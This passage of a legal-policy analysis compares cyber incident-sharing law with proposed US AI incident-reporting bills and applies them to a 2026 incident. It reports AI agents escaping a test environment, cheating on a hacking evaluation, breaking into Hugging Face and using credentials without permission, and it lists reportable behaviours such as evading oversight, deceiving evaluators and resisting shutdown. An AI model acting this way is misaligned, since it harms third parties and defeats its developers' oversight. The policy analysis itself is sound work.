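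Daniel and FS-ISAC both supported renewal, so they had no obvious reason to understate the damage. But they were describing organizations whose members already shared regularly and had agreements in place. A small company with no agreement might have reacted differently. A source told Axios that sharing varied between large and small companies during the lapse.

The lapse was also a weak test because many companies expected Congress to reverse it. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*, an executive at the security firm Halcyon said the company would keep sharing as though the protections still applied because it anticipated a renewal. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2025) told members about a Senate bill that would renew the Act retroactively to October 1. That bill did not pass, but Wiley noted that the February 2026 renewal was retroactive.

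A company that thought Congress was 90% likely to restore its immunity for anything it shared during the gap would expect only a tenth of the legal risk it would face after a permanent repeal. If it kept sharing, that would be weak evidence that it would also share after a permanent repeal.

The government shutdown biases the test in the opposite direction. It began on the same day as the first lapse and ended with it, so furloughs at federal agencies might explain any decline in sharing with them. Healthcare Facilities Today's *CISA Lapse Amid Government Shutdown Raises Concerns for Healthcare Cybersecurity* reports that Health-ISAC's security chief predicted health companies would share less because of both the shutdown and the loss of the Act. Cuts to CISA's staff and budget over the same year also make longer comparisons difficult.

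The second lapse is even less informative. It lasted four days, two of them a weekend.

Despite these problems, the lapses are evidence against the most extreme predictions, because sharing did not stop immediately and at least some established groups continued much as before. There is better evidence for a smaller effect, since lawyers reviewed more decisions and sharing with the government slowed for a time.

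Daniel also thought the Act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Any such loss would not appear in existing members' figures. Davis Wright Tremaine also warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan.

CISA could improve the evidence by publishing, without names, how many indicators each private AIS participant supplied in the weeks before, during and after the first lapse. AIS connections are automated, so a company that suddenly stopped sending indicators would probably have chosen to stop. If several stopped on October 1 and resumed in mid-November, the case for the protections would be much stronger.

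### What CIRCIA can show

CIRCIA provides no evidence yet because its reporting duty has not taken effect. Once it does, CISA will almost certainly receive more reports, but the increase alone will not show that the protections encouraged reporting. The protections and the duty will take effect at the same time, and most companies will report because the law requires it.

Voluntary reports will be better evidence of the protections' effect, because organizations outside the rule's scope will have the protections without the obligation to report. If those organizations report more often, the protections may be part of the reason, although publicity about the new rule could also increase reporting. CISA already collects voluntary incident reports, and its counts from before the rule could serve as a baseline, which AIS never had.

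The protections might also make required reports more candid. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies told CISA with what court cases or independent investigations later revealed about the same incidents. They would need CISA's cooperation, because the reports are exempt from public disclosure.

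## How AI incident-reporting proposals borrow the protections

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced AI models to report to the Secretary of Commerce and would protect their reports in terms very close to CIRCIA's. Moran's office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear, formal way of learning when something goes wrong with such a model.

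### What developers would have to report

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill gives Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers pose enough risk to be covered. Those developers would then have to report:

- attempts by a model to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems
- theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), credible attempts at theft, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out of a test environment
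- an ability to speed up serious cyberattacks
- an ability, shown without prompting, to automate much of AI research, if the developer sees serious implications for national security or public safety
- an ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise make
- near misses, in which something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented serious harm
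- anything else that Commerce adds by regulation

Three of these categories concern what a model can do, so a developer might have to report a dangerous ability before anyone had misused it, whereas CIRCIA covers only incidents that have happened.

The Moran bill would give a developer seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these things has occurred. Commerce would have to set a faster schedule for imminent or ongoing dangers, and developers would have to supplement their reports as they learn more. CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but CISA has not proposed a fine for late reporting alone. Under the Moran bill, Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Commerce could also inspect records and issue subpoenas.

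The category on evading oversight has no minimum level of harm, so it could produce many reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that two AI companies and independent researchers are looking into tens of thousands of cases of model behavior that evaluators would find problematic. If even a tenth of these qualified, Commerce would have thousands of reports to read. Companies have also complained that CISA's proposed rule would produce too many reports.

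### The protections compared with CIRCIA's

Like CIRCIA, the Moran bill exempts reports from federal, state, local and tribal records laws, and preserves privilege and trade-secret protection. It also bars reports from evidence, along with any material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting them, a phrase CIRCIA also uses.

The Moran bill's evidentiary bar is narrower than CIRCIA's in one respect. It applies only in proceedings against the developer that filed the report, while CIRCIA's applies in any proceeding, whoever the defendant is. If an AI agent broke into a cloud company and customers sued the company, the Moran bill's bar would not stop their lawyers from asking for the AI developer's report.

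The Moran bill's bar on regulatory use looks broader than CIRCIA's. It lacks CIRCIA's "solely" limit and CIRCIA's exception for regulators that accept the same report, and it expressly forbids enforcement actions based on reported information. But it lets any agency use a report to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. An agency that ordered a developer to stop using a dangerous model would have a good argument that it was mitigating such a risk.

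AI developers might have more protection from prosecution under the Moran bill than victims of cyber incidents have under CIRCIA. Prosecutors can still use the facts in a CIRCIA report. The Moran bill lets Commerce share reports with law enforcement, but the restrictions on their use still apply. If courts treat a prosecution as an enforcement action, prosecutors could not use the information at all.

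Because the bill has no submission immunity, a software vendor could sue a developer for describing a flaw in the vendor's product to Commerce. CIRCIA would require a court to dismiss such a suit. The evidentiary bar may make this omission matter less, because it would keep the vendor from using the report to prove its case.

Both measures preserve underlying liability, but the Moran bill preserves it where someone can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report". A developer might argue that records are not independent if an investigator found them by following leads in the report. If courts agreed, developers would have the protection that companies have wanted from CIRCIA, against the use of a report as a "roadmap". Injured companies would be less affected, since they would not normally see the report.

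The extensive overlap in wording makes it reasonable to infer that CIRCIA influenced the bill, but it does not prove that Moran's staff copied the earlier law. The bill never cites CIRCIA, and congressional drafters often reuse standard phrases.

### Other bills and state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk, and actual catastrophic harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to report it to law enforcement within 24 hours.

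These definitions could take years to settle. The FRONTIER Act, for example, does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a brief escape from a test environment would count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" recalls CIRCIA, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

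The FRONTIER Act offers confidentiality but not immunity. The Commerce official who receives the reports must restrict access to staff who need them, and publishes only anonymized totals in an annual report to Congress and the president. But state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports, and can then sue developers that break the bill's reporting and transparency rules for up to $1 million a day. A developer would therefore be reporting to officials who may also be investigating it.

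*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the incident-reporting requirements that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for most reports and exempts them from the state's public records law, but does not bar their use in court. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the state laws cap total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, far below what daily federal fines could reach.

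| | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 7 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from federal and state records laws | Restricted access within government | Exempt from state records law |
| Evidentiary bar | Yes | None in the reporting section | None |
| Regulatory-use bar | Yes, with broad exceptions | None in the reporting section | None |
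| Submission immunity | None | None in the reporting section | None |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, from Jacobs' office). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This added liability would give developers more reason not to report incidents.

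Transformer also describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. A strict bar on regulatory use of incident reports would fit badly with such a system, because officials deciding whether to approve a model would have to ignore the developer's own reports about it.

Some bills would instead protect developers from liability for the harm their models cause, which neither CIRCIA nor the Moran bill does. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers a conditional liability shield in return for disclosing how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

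### Whether cyber law already covers AI events

Some AI incidents are also cyber incidents. If hackers steal model weights, they have taken confidential data from a company's computers, and the developer can share the hackers' methods under the 2015 Act like any other victim. A company can also share the methods of an AI agent that breaks into its systems, since the Act's definitions concern threats to information systems and do not require a human attacker.

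A model that lies to its developer about its abilities, or that can explain how to make a biological weapon, need not compromise any system. Neither case would normally produce a cyber threat indicator or a reportable CIRCIA incident, so a developer could not rely on the cyber laws to protect a report about it.

CIRCIA also places the duty to report on the organization that experiences an incident. If a developer's AI agent attacks another company, that company would have to report the attack if the final rule covers it. The developer would have to report only if it is also covered and its own systems were affected.

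Bills that only extend the 2015 Act would leave these gaps. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have extended the Act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). When they turned its rules on advanced models into the FRONTIER Act, they left out the draft's cybersecurity provisions.

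Lawmakers have also proposed separate antitrust rules for AI. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill on how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about the risks of advanced models. The bill was introduced on July 23, and the Senate version followed the same day. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption already covers the exchange of cyber threat information, so the new bill would matter most for other risks, such as deception.

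### The Hugging Face incident under the Moran bill

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

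| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders responsible do not know about the message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and take credentials |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
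| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

If the Moran bill had been law and had covered these models, OpenAI would have had seven days to report the incident after learning of it. Its announcement came two days after the alert, well within that limit. But its own team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, during training. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the team's did, a report would have been due by June 7 at the latest, more than a month before the agents entered Hugging Face.

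OpenAI might have argued that the July behavior was exempt, because the bill excludes attempts to evade control that come solely from an evaluation designed to elicit them, if the model is not in production and the behavior does not indicate how it would act in production. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's production setup could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the test was meant to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not an attack on another company. The agents had also shown a serious hacking ability, which the bill lists separately, with no exception for evaluations.

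Hugging Face would have had no right to see OpenAI's report. If it had sued OpenAI, it could not have obtained the report in discovery or used it as evidence. It could still have used OpenAI's public statements and its own records, which included more than 17,000 logged events. It could also have demanded the agents' logs and questioned OpenAI's staff, because the logs and the staff's knowledge don't exist solely for the report.

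All this depends on Hugging Face knowing whom to sue. On July 16 it did not know which model had attacked it. The Moran bill would not require a developer to notify the company its model harmed, so OpenAI could have complied by telling only Commerce. Commerce could probably have warned Hugging Face in order to reduce the risk, but the bill would not have required it to.

Other victims might have learned even less. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 28 that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners. Without being told, an owner who had noticed nothing would have had no reason to look for evidence.

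A state attorney general who read Hugging Face's announcement could have investigated and demanded OpenAI's records under state law, but could not have used OpenAI's report to bring a case against the company. Commerce could have used the report to check whether OpenAI had reported on time. A report due on June 7 that arrived on July 21 would have been 44 days late, and the maximum fine would have been $88 million. The actual fine might have been far smaller, because Commerce would have had to consider good faith and culpability.

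A report must include the date of discovery, so a late report would be evidence against the company that filed it. A developer that has already missed the deadline might therefore decide not to report, although the daily fines would make that choice more expensive if Commerce found out.

Journalists could not have obtained the report from Commerce, and the bill does not require a public summary. The public would have relied on what the two companies chose to publish, as it did in practice.

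### Whether AI developers should have the same protections

The main objection to the analogy is that an organization reporting a cyber incident is usually the victim, while an AI developer may have caused harm to someone else. OpenAI, for example, would have been reporting what its own agents did to Hugging Face. It seems less fair to limit an injured company's evidence to protect the company whose product injured it.

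The difference is not absolute, because AI developers can be victims too. OpenAI's agents also compromised its own research systems, and a developer whose weights are stolen is an ordinary cyber victim. Nor does CIRCIA require reporters to be blameless. It would protect a report from a water utility that had failed to install a patch. But the utility's customers would know that their water had stopped, while people affected by an AI incident might not know about it unless the developer reported it.

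Supporters of the protections can reply, as they can for CIRCIA, that the underlying liability survives. This is a good reply for Hugging Face, which had detailed logs and soon knew who was responsible. It is much weaker for someone whose account an agent used without their noticing. A duty to notify injured parties would help, but neither the Moran bill nor the FRONTIER Act's reporting section includes one.

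Anonymizing reports is also harder for AI because few companies develop the most advanced models. When CISA removes a hospital's name from a report, the report could be about any of thousands of hospitals. The FRONTIER Act's strictest requirements would apply to about five companies, so readers might identify a developer from the type of model or the date of a known outage. Commerce would have to remove more detail to protect a developer's identity, which would make the published information less useful.

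Protections for reporting may be more useful under the Moran bill than under CIRCIA, even though a mandatory duty backed by fines and subpoenas might need less encouragement than a voluntary one. Fines work only if Commerce can discover what a developer failed to report. A ransomware attack often disrupts services that customers use, while a model that deceives its evaluators may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs. Commerce would therefore depend heavily on the developer's willingness to look for that evidence and describe it candidly.

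Near misses and other important AI incidents can stay hidden unless developers disclose them, though developers sometimes do so without the Moran bill's protections. The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI lists other cases that became public only because developers disclosed them. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

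Supporters can also point to the uncertainty of early reports. OpenAI's first announcement mentioned a "pre-release model", but a week later the company clarified that this was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. A company that expects opponents to use such errors in court may wait until it is certain, or leave out anything it cannot prove. An evidentiary bar reduces that risk for a report to Commerce, but not for a public statement like OpenAI's.

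A developer might withhold an incident because it fears liability, but also because it wants to avoid a delayed release, bad publicity or revealing a new capability to competitors. In the Hugging Face case, the cause seems to have been simpler. According to OpenAI, one team saw a warning sign in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know its significance. Legal protection would not have fixed that problem. A reporting deadline might have helped, by giving OpenAI a reason to make sure its teams told the right people.
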